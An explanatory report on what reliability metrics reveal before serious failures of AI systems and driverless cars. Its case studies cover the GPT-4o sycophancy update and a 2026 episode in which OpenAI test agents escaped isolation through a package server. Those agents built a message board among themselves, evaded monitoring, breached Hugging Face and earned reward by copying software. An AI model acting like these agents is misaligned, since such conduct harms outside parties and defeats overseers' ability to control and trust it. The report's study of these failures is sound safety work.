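# What reliability metrics show before rare, serious failures of deployed AI systems

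## What do reliability metrics record, and what do they miss?

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) cites a joint ISO/IEC vocabulary that defines reliability as an item's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions. Aviation and nuclear power have measured reliability in this sense for decades. Operators of AI systems now record success rates for AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out multi-step tasks with software tools), flagged conversations for chatbots, and collisions per mile for driverless cars. Long stretches of these records contain no serious failure, and how informative such a stretch is depends first on what the metrics count.

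### Failure, exposure and rate

In classical reliability engineering, a failure is a departure of the delivered service from the correct one. For AI agents, there is often no agreement on what correct service is. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route. An agent can also deliver something that looks acceptable but breaks a constraint nobody had written down. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use a stricter standard and also count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure. The same system will have fewer recorded failures under a narrower definition.

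Severity is the amount of harm a failure causes. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder. The other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive and once overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild. A *rare serious failure* is one that causes great harm and happens so seldom that most observation periods contain none.

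*Exposure* is the amount of use over which an operator counts failures, measured in units such as tasks, tool calls, conversations, miles or hours. A failure rate is failures divided by exposure, and a count of failures means very little without the exposure. Pan and colleagues show this with the disengagements (moments when a test car left autonomous mode) that four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo reported 224 disengagements and Zoox 58, but Waymo drove so much farther that its rate was lower, at 0.083 per 1,000 miles compared with 0.593 for Zoox.

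Even a proper rate can appear to show a trend that the data don't establish. Waymo's disengagements per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but the monthly counts had about twice the variance that a simple random process would produce. When Pan and colleagues widened the error margins to account for this, the decline was indistinguishable from no change. The declines at Cruise (7% a month) and Pony AI (14%) were still distinguishable from no change after the same correction.

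According to Pan and colleagues, AI agents still lack a comparable repository, one that records each failure together with the amount of use over which it occurred. Existing incident registries help people learn about causes, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because a doubling of entries could mean that agents have become twice as dangerous or that people are using them twice as much.

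A failure rate averages over a whole period, but the risk of failure may change within it. The *hazard rate* is the chance that a system which has not yet failed will fail in the next unit of time or use. A month with few or no failures is a fair guide to the next month only if the hazard rate stays roughly the same. Engineers often draw the hazard rate as a "bathtub curve", which starts high, falls and stays flat through the system's useful life, then rises again as parts wear out. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, applies the curve to AI: early failures come from design flaws and bad training data, random failures from unexpected inputs, and wear-out failures from a world that drifts away from the training data. The hazard rate can also change within a single conversation. Pan and colleagues cite a study of long dialogues under adversarial pressure in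 which abrupt shifts of meaning sharply raised the hazard of an inconsistent answer.

### Signals that come before harm

In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline's customer-service agent must verify a caller's identity before it opens an account. On a routine call, it skips the check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller was the account holder, so no harm followed. This is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The agent's habit of accepting a booking reference as proof is a *precursor*, an event or condition that forms part of the path to a serious failure and can be seen before it. Unlike the near miss, which ended with the call, a precursor may be a standing condition that persists for months, such as an overly broad permission.

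The number of accounts opened to impostors is a *lagging indicator* because it counts harm that has already happened. The share of calls on which the agent skips verification could be a *leading indicator*, a measure that changes before harm happens and so could warn of it, but this has to be checked against data. If the share jumps and no serious failure follows, the jump was a *false alarm*.

If an impostor uses the shortcut, the agent changes the booking, the conversation ends politely and the log shows a completed task. This is a *silent failure*, one that sets off no alarm while it is happening, and it slightly raises the operator's success rate. The arrangement also has high *fragility*, the degree to which a small disturbance can cause a large failure, because a single leaked list of booking references would open every account on it.

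### The metrics that operators keep

| Metric | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Share of time the service is up and responding | Whether the responses are right or the actions safe |
| Average task success | Share of tasks completed | Severity, and whether the same tasks fail each time |
| Consistency over repeated runs | Whether one task ends the same way every time; in the strict form, whether all of *k* attempts succeed | Severity |
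| Drift | Change over time in the inputs, or in results on fixed test cases | Dangers already present when measurement began |
| Flagged conversations | Chats that a classifier, a reviewer or a user marked as harmful | Harmful chats that nobody marked |
| Collisions per mile | Crashes divided by distance driven | Hazardous driving that ended without a crash |

Availability is the oldest of these metrics and the least informative about AI. Rabanser and colleagues exclude it from their framework because it depends on the servers and hardly at all on the agent's behavior. Drift matters because test results hold for the tested configuration, and a new model version, a changed document collection or an altered tool can invalidate them without causing any visible failure.

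The number of flagged conversations depends on how many harmful chats took place and how many of them the classifier caught, so a fall may mean that users and the model are behaving better or that the classifier no longer recognises what they do. Collisions, at least violent ones, are harder to overlook, but they are rare and come late, so researchers often use disengagements, which are plentiful. However, a disengagement usually depends on a human's decision to take over, and Pan and colleagues warn that the measure misses hazardous driving in which nobody intervened. They also advise against pooling disengagements with collisions unless the analyst has an explicit model of severity.

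Measuring consistency can distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts. If its failures are random, it has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of succeeding five times in a row on a given task. If it instead always fails on the same tenth of the tasks and never on the rest, it succeeds five times in a row on 90% of them. In the second case, the operator can identify the tasks that fail and route them to a person.

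Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's consistency by running each task several times, computing the share of successes *p*, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed. The team corrected it after four readers noticed the mistake, so the preprint's consistency figures are out of date.

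### Why an average says little about the tail

If an agent handles 100,000 tasks, gets the format wrong on 1,000 of them and deletes a customer's database once, the formatting errors lower its success rate by one percentage point and the deletion lowers it by a thousandth of a point. An update that halved the formatting errors but made deletions ten times as common would still raise the success rate. Pan and colleagues describe the severity of failures in agentic AI as "heavy-tailed", meaning that most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. The catastrophic failures therefore cause much of the harm but have little effect on the average success rate.

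The usual remedy is to weight failures by severity, so that risk becomes the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score this way, using a language model to judge each transcript and weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. The worst possible action therefore counts only four times as much as a minor one. One agent in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public table of the results, broke a constraint on about 6% of its tasks and still has a safety score of 0.97. Rabanser and colleagues call safety violations a "tail phenomenon", keep the safety score out of their overall reliability figure, and recommend treating any deterioration in it as a hard constraint.

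Very high accuracy would reduce the problem but not remove it. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that autonomous work in high-stakes settings needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the nature of the remaining failures stops mattering. Even at 99.999%, a service that handles a million tasks a day would fail at ten of them, and the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish a misnamed folder from a deleted drive.

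### How far agent reliability has risen

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* is the most systematic attempt so far to measure what average success rates leave out. Its twelve metrics fall under four dimensions taken from safety-critical engineering. Consistency is how similarly the agent behaves over repeated runs. Robustness is how well it keeps working when tools fail, data formats change or a user rephrases a request. Predictability is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how often and how badly it breaks constraints.

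The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning; the team used the 165 tasks in its validation split. τ-bench simulates airline customer service; the team used the 26 of its 50 tasks whose answer keys earlier researchers had found to be error-free. Each model attempted every task five times under ordinary conditions. Further runs used reworded instructions, altered data formats and tool faults injected with 20% probability.

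Accuracy across the 15 agents ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Overall reliability, scored from 0 to 1, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, and outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.87. The three agents with about 80% accuracy score between 0.84 and 0.86 on reliability, while the highest-scoring agent has 74.6% accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where two of the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no more reliable than their predecessors.

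These numbers support the claim that reliability lags behind capability, though less clearly than the headline suggests. The overall score is the mean of consistency, predictability and robustness. Between the lowest-ranked agent and the highest, robustness rose from 0.92 to 0.94, consistency from 0.72 to 0.82 and predictability from 0.43 to 0.84, so predictability accounts for roughly three quarters of the gain. Predictability depends partly on accuracy. It equals one minus the mean squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, so an agent that always claims complete certainty scores exactly its own accuracy. On the other hand, a scale that ends at 1 can make real progress look small. The shortfall from perfect reliability fell by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13. Rabanser and colleagues concede that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly in absolute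 terms. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before.

The results on confidence are the most discouraging for anyone hoping for a warning before failure. If an agent's confidence were reliably lower on the tasks it was about to fail, it would provide an early warning with no extra work. Calibration, the match between average confidence and average success, has improved in recent models, but discrimination, the ability of confidence scores to distinguish individual successes from individual failures, has not kept pace. On τ-bench, most models' scores distinguished the two no better than chance, and only those of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

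The study includes only 955 ordinary runs of each model, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would most likely appear in none of them. Better scores on the measured dimensions also may not carry over to the unmeasured ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises an older Stanford study of more than 500 image-recognition models, in which almost every change to the training improved only one of five reliability metrics. The main exception was starting from a model pre-trained on broad data.

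### Two kinds of calm

The word "stable" can describe two largely unrelated conditions. A *quiet record* is a period of operation in which no serious failure was recorded. A *steady metric* is a measure that fluctuates little over time, whatever its level. The least accurate agent in the Princeton table is steady, with an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than most of its rivals, mainly because it repeatedly fails the same tasks. A fleet of cars that kills one person every year at the same rate per mile has a steady metric but not a quiet record, while a chatbot whose weekly flag count varies widely may never have done serious harm. Evidence that steady metrics precede breakdowns is therefore not evidence about quiet records, or vice versa.

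### How a record comes to be quiet

When reliability metrics show no serious failures, the simplest explanation is that none occurred. That could be because the system is safe or because the conditions that would trigger a failure have not arisen yet.

A failure may also have happened unnoticed. Examples include silent failures, harms outside the operator's definition of failure, and harms that appear where the operator does not look, such as in a customer's bank account. Operators can check for this by planting known faults and counting how many their monitoring catches, which is one purpose of the fault-injection tests that Pan and colleagues recommend. A monitor that misses half of the planted faults has probably missed real ones.

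In other cases a person or classifier flagged something, but no one acted on it. A reviewer closes a flagged chat as harmless, or an engineer mutes an alarm that has been false before. Pan and colleagues name unclear escalation paths, incomplete incident classification and automation bias (people's tendency to defer to a machine) among the conditions that determine whether an organisation manages to contain a technical fault. When a record shows few incidents because flags were ignored, better detectors don't help. The remedy is to check what happened to a sample of old flags.

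### Three readings of calm

People draw opposite conclusions from the same record without serious failures because they disagree about whether a safe system or a dangerous one was more likely to produce it.

Some people take the absence of serious failures as evidence of safety because they think a dangerous system would have failed by now. Each additional mile or task without a serious failure makes higher failure rates less likely, provided that the monitoring works and the conditions of use stay the same.

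Others argue that a record without serious failures is no evidence of safety, or too little to justify changing one's view. If a dangerous system fails once in a million tasks and the record covers ten thousand, the record will nearly always look the same as a safe system's. If the failure goes undetected, the two records will look the same no matter how many tasks they cover.

The remaining view is that a period with few recorded incidents is a warning, for one of two reasons. It may be a symptom of an existing danger, as when staff have stopped reporting problems. Or a long run without trouble may create the danger by leading people to watch less closely, reduce safeguards and give the system more authority, until a small disturbance is enough to cause a large failure. In that case, the risk should rise the longer the run lasts.

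## What did the metrics of chatbots and driverless cars show before serious failures?

Published accounts show what operators were measuring before failures in two chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and two driverless taxi fleets, Cruise and Waymo. The failures ranged in severity from a few weeks of poor answers to a car that dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

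On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when it should not have. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the pre-launch checks. Offline evaluations scored the model on fixed sets of test questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Experts talked with the model at length to judge how it felt to use. An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use.

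Before OpenAI launched an update to GPT‑4o, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. After the launch, the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts of the failure estimates how many of them came to harm, so its severity is unknown.

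The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward would also help explain the good A/B results. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then tested it partly by counting them, so the test was not an independent check.

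The one sign of trouble was that some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but no evaluation before launch measured either. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few testers' impressions. It launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

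After two days of monitoring, OpenAI had concluded by Sunday 27 April from early usage and user feedback that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. Their doubts became public only because OpenAI chose to publish a longer account three days later.

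### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

Anthropic's case involved much less harm. Between August and early September 2025, three bugs in the software and servers that run Claude made some of its answers worse, but caused no known serious injury or loss. The case is useful because *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains in unusual detail why the company's metrics did not reveal the problem.

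Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and releases them to a small "canary" group before everyone else. These checks did not show the degradation users were reporting. On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 25 and 26 August, Anthropic deployed two faulty changes. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the model discard the most probable next word. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the routing error much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

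A fault this small is hard to see in an average. If a model normally answers 90% of a 1,000-question benchmark correctly, chance alone will typically move its score by about one percentage point between runs, while a fault in 0.8% of requests can lower it by at most 0.8 points. Anthropic acknowledges that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and says that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which also hid the damage. The company was also not running its quality evaluations continuously on the live service, where the routing error occurred.

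The average also didn't show how unevenly the harm was spread among users. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. During this period, about 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Other users noticed nothing, and the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

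Users gave an early sign of the problem when they began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. When complaints jumped on 29 August, its engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules slowed the search by limiting when engineers could read conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic fixed the routing logic on 4 September, 30 days after the error began, and finished distributing the fix two weeks later.

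One of the bugs had been present long before it did visible damage. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most probable word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in an operation that quickly finds the most probable words. The workaround had hidden this fault for eight months.

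### Cruise before October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco and several other cities. On 27 September 2023, it reported that over their first million driverless miles, its cars had 65% fewer collisions per mile than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, and 74% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury.

Five days later, on 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

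Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's report came out in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the car's software had wrongly registered a side collision, so the car tried to move out of the flow of traffic. The woman's legs were in view of one of the car's cameras throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise employees knew about the dragging before they met regulators the next day, but played a video of the crash, in some meetings over a poor connection, without pointing out the dragging. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

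The published comparison was unlikely to reveal this failure. In its November 2023 recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one such crash in a million miles was between 1% and 10%. Human drivers also rarely have serious crashes of any kind, so a million miles is far too few to establish how often a car seriously injures people.

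The warning signs before the crash were less specific than those at OpenAI. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on an emergency call, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet while the department investigated. Cruise complied and continued to operate. The fire-engine crash was a reason to doubt that the cars could handle unusual situations, but it did not show what a car would do with a person underneath it. The clearest precursor was the software's rule for pulling over after a collision, which collisions per mile did not measure. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

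### Waymo in 2025 and 2026

Alphabet's Waymo publishes the most detailed safety record of any driverless-taxi operator. It counts crashes from its federally required reports, regardless of fault, and compares them with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. It adjusts the human figures because its cars drive more in some parts of a city than in others. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

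| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

Waymo's rate of serious crashes has been far below the human benchmark in every recent update. EVMagz reported 91% fewer serious injuries over 96 million miles to June 2025. Waymo then reported 92% at 170 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported 94% at 220 million, and the latest figure is 95%. These small improvements mean little, because the latest figure implies about three serious crashes, compared with 58 at the human benchmark rate, and one more crash would have lowered it to 93%. The overall gap is much too large to be due to chance.

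While these figures were improving, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2025. In December, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update their software, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. By late January 2026, Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped buses in Austin at least 19 times since the school year began.

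The problem continued after the recall. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, a Waymo car near a stopped bus in Austin sent a prompt for help to a remote assistant in Michigan on 12 January 2026. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and there was no crash. Another incident two days later involved a bus on a special-needs route.

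None of these passes affects Waymo's published crash rates. To match the human data, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, so the comparison would omit even a crash that its car helped cause without contact. The warning came instead from reports by the Austin school district. The passes were also far more common than the harm they might precede. One city recorded at least 19 illegal passes in about half a school year, while Waymo's entire driverless record in five areas contains about three serious crashes. Waymo and NHTSA both treated the passes as a safety defect before a child was hurt, although the software update did not fully correct it.

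Two collisions in 2026 were closer to the kind of event that Waymo's crash rates measure. On 23 January, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road. Waymo said the car had slowed from 17 miles per hour to under 6, according to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). The child reported minor injuries, and the NTSB and NHTSA began investigations. Waymo said that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. The Robot Report noted that this was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

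In August, a pedestrian died in Dallas after another vehicle hit the person and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo car. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) bases its account on information from Waymo and the Dallas police. The crash began much like the one that ended Cruise's operations in San Francisco. The Dallas crash happened after the period covered by the latest data and in a city that the published comparison does not cover, so it can't show whether the metrics had been a good guide.

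The independent evidence is favourable but less uniform. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers, but this result is based on little driving, as Waymo had driven only 3.22 million miles there by June 2025, according to EVMagz. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The record is therefore strong evidence about crashes on those roads, but much weaker evidence about other hazards or places.

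### How many known failures were silent

In each of these cases, people noticed something that the main metrics did not show. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) tried to measure how often monitoring fails this way. She collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company postmortems and the press, and judged how each came to light. She called a failure "immediate" if an alert fired within minutes, "delayed" if people discovered it within hours or days, and "silent" if it surfaced only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks or months later. By her count, 19 of the 36 (53%) were silent.

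The result is plausible but rough. Bajaj labelled every incident herself. A second engineer independently classified 20 of them by type of failure and agreed with her each time, but nobody else checked whether the failures were silent. The result also depends on the boundary between delayed and silent failures. Bajaj classes an unannounced change in GPT-4's behaviour in March 2023 as silent, but developers noticed it after about a week, so it seems to be a borderline case under her definition.

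Five of the 19 silent incidents were failures of the evaluation system itself, a category that Bajaj defines as silent. Without that category, 14 of 31 incidents were silent, or 45%. Some of the remaining cases also fit poorly in a study of deployed AI, such as the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was conventional accounting software. Bajaj's wider dataset contains 14 more incidents that she composed from patterns in company failures. She excludes these from the 53% figure, and they can't provide independent support for it.

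It is also unclear whether the true share is higher or lower. The share is too low to the extent that the collection omits silent failures nobody ever discovers, and too high to the extent that it omits failures that set off an alarm and end within minutes, which rarely reach a court or a newspaper. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, sampling error alone would leave a range of roughly 37% to 68%. The incidents do show that operators' alarms have often missed failures serious enough to reach courts and regulators, but not how often an operator whose record shows no problems has a silent failure under way.

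### How few incidents reach company filings

People outside a company often have to rely on what it discloses. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) measured how many publicly known AI incidents appear in companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news reports, and kept the 307 they could confidently link to a domestic company listed in the United States. These incidents occurred at 21 companies, and more than half of the incidents were at Alphabet or Meta.

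For each incident, Chincholikar and Chawla searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports over the following 12 months. The reports specifically identified four of the 307 incidents (1.3%). Three more appeared only through a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or an investigation, for a total of seven at most. For 278 incidents, the reports contained general language about the same kind of technology or harm but did not identify the event. That language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of those cases. To check their results, they read every relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no disclosures that their search had missed.

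Incidents were most likely to appear in the filings when they cost the company money or led to formal legal action. The Cruise crash was among the exceptions, with a reported cost to General Motors of about $478 million. The severity of the harm made no detectable difference, but with only seven disclosed incidents, the study could have missed a large effect. US law requires companies to report only the AI incidents that a reasonable investor would consider important, and Chincholikar and Chawla stress that an omission is not evidence of a violation.

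*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a similar pattern. It combined three incident databases and examined 1,901 incidents for which the companies involved had made filings both before and after. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. In half of the cases, the company disclosed the type of risk involved neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information that people rely on.

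A filing that mentions no AI incident is therefore very weak evidence that none occurred. If the rate in the sample of 307 held generally, a company that had a publicly known incident would not name it about 98.7% of the time, which is almost as often as a company that had no incident to name. Public counts have to come from journalists, courts and researchers instead, and these sources miss failures that attract no attention. The sample also leaves out incidents that involved only private companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private over this period, and what is known about their two cases comes largely from accounts they chose to publish.

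### The missing comparison group

All of this evidence is flawed because companies write postmortems after failures, but hardly anyone investigates equally calm periods that ended without one. A study of failures can estimate how often a sign was present beforehand. To tell whether the sign is a useful warning, we also need to know how often it was present when no failure followed.

The value of the testers' doubts about GPT-4o as a warning depends on how often testers also had doubts about updates that turned out well. Suppose a company releases 100 updates, two turn out badly, and testers had doubts about both. If they also had doubts about 30 of the 98 good updates, about 6% of the updates they doubted failed, compared with 2% of all updates, and acting on their doubts would have meant holding back 30 good updates to stop two bad ones. If they had doubts about only three of the good updates,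 the figure rises from 6% to 40%. The postmortems of the two failures would read the same either way. OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch, but it describes testers' impressions of only one.

The same difficulty affects good metrics. Companies seldom launch a model whose evaluations look bad, so good evaluations come before nearly every launch, including the successful ones. The reassuring numbers before every failure described here show that good metrics don't rule out failure, but not that they make it more likely, so these cases don't support treating such numbers as a warning sign. Accounts of the 2026 incidents with AI agents have the same limitation.

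Waymo's data are a partial exception because they include miles driven without a crash, which allows a comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers. But the data lack an equally complete record of possible warning signs of a crash, such as illegal passes of school buses, and of how often Waymo cars and human drivers encountered a stopped bus. Without these records, nobody can say how much an illegal pass raises the risk of a later injury, or whether Waymo's cars passed buses illegally more often than human drivers do.

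An investigator who knows how a case ended can usually find apparent warnings in months of messages and test results. The user complaints Anthropic received in early August 2025 look like an obvious warning now, but at the time they arrived among the complaints that every popular service receives. A team that investigated every similar cluster might have spent most of its time finding nothing.

Operators could collect the missing evidence by recording warning signs before they know the outcome. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to formally weigh testers' impressions at every launch and to block a launch because of them even when the A/B results look good. If it kept a record of those impressions and later compared them with what happened, it could estimate how often testers' unease was a false alarm. But if it blocks a launch, no one learns whether the update would have caused harm.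 A trial with volunteers, which OpenAI said it might add before some launches, could partly answer this while exposing fewer people to the risk.

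## What signals came before the 2026 incidents with AI agents?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI learned of its own role a week later. Its records from the preceding months come from three settings: internal use, in which employees give agents real work; training, in which models learn by trial and error; and evaluations, which test what a model can do. A record of few problems in one setting may be poor evidence about the others.

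### The monitoring figures of March

In March 2026, OpenAI reported on five months of monitoring the coding agents its employees use. An AI monitor, which was GPT-5.4 Thinking by the time of the report, examined each agent's inputs, reasoning and actions, and passed the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. Across tens of millions of trajectories (full records of individual agent runs), the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity.

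OpenAI found little misbehaviour in this record, but some agents had tried to evade monitoring or upload files to the public internet. OpenAI concluded that its models too readily worked around restrictions to finish a task, and said it had seen no sign of scheming or self-preservation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face four months later were also trying to pass their assigned tasks.

The less sensitive the monitor was, the less can be inferred from the absence of top-level alerts. OpenAI's main reassurance was that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, along with other cases. This is a modest test, because employees report only what they notice. The monitoring also concentrated on coding work, as OpenAI acknowledged in its 26 August technical report on the breach. The July failure began in research workloads, which the monitoring largely did not cover.

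### What OpenAI's staff saw from May to July

The breach began with ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents try to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolated environments to contain them. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a shared internal server.

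The first problems appeared during training. On 8 May, an agent that could not reach files it needed for its task tried and failed to get to the internet through the package server. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, until the server became an improvised message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet. The table lists the signals that people at OpenAI noticed from then on.

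| Date | Signal | Who noticed | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board; agents reaching the internet against the rules | An internal team | OpenAI reports no decision |
| 27 June | Security tool flags agents scanning the internal network | On-call responders | Let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | Package server goes down under heavy agent traffic | Incident responders | Take it offline, rebuild it, revoke credentials; evaluations resume on 7 July |
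| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a breach | OpenAI, as a customer | Ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Security tool flags unusual use of internal accounts | Incident responders | Begin stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |

The observation in May apparently did not reach the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. In early July, they still did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

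On 27 June, the responders correctly traced the alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board and moving through the network. They advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents had gained administrator rights on the package server the evening before, but in OpenAI's account, evidence of this appears only in the investigation of 5 July.

In the second investigation, the responders found unauthorised accounts and a compromise at administrator level, and they acted within a day. However, after repairing the server, they let the same kind of agents use it again. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

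Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used a new message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. All this passed through a server that OpenAI had rebuilt days earlier because of a compromise, yet the company's timeline contains no alert between the restart on 7 July and the one on 19 July.

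Agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the alert of 19 July. OpenAI describes that attack as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. It connected the two the next day, when credentials in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have learned of its role from Hugging Face's investigation instead. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because it did not alert the researchers running the evaluation.

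Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that on 19 July the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. According to OpenAI's timeline, this happened more than two and a half hours after the alert and nearly three hours before responders began stopping the runs.

### What the training data showed afterwards

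After the breach, OpenAI searched old training runs for signs of the same behaviour. In one run that contributed to the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious forms, such as sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. Anyone tracking only the overall rate would have missed this increase.

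In another measurement, agents probed out-of-bounds parts of their environment more and more often as training went on. Training sometimes rewarded this. For example, one agent that had to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original and received full credit.

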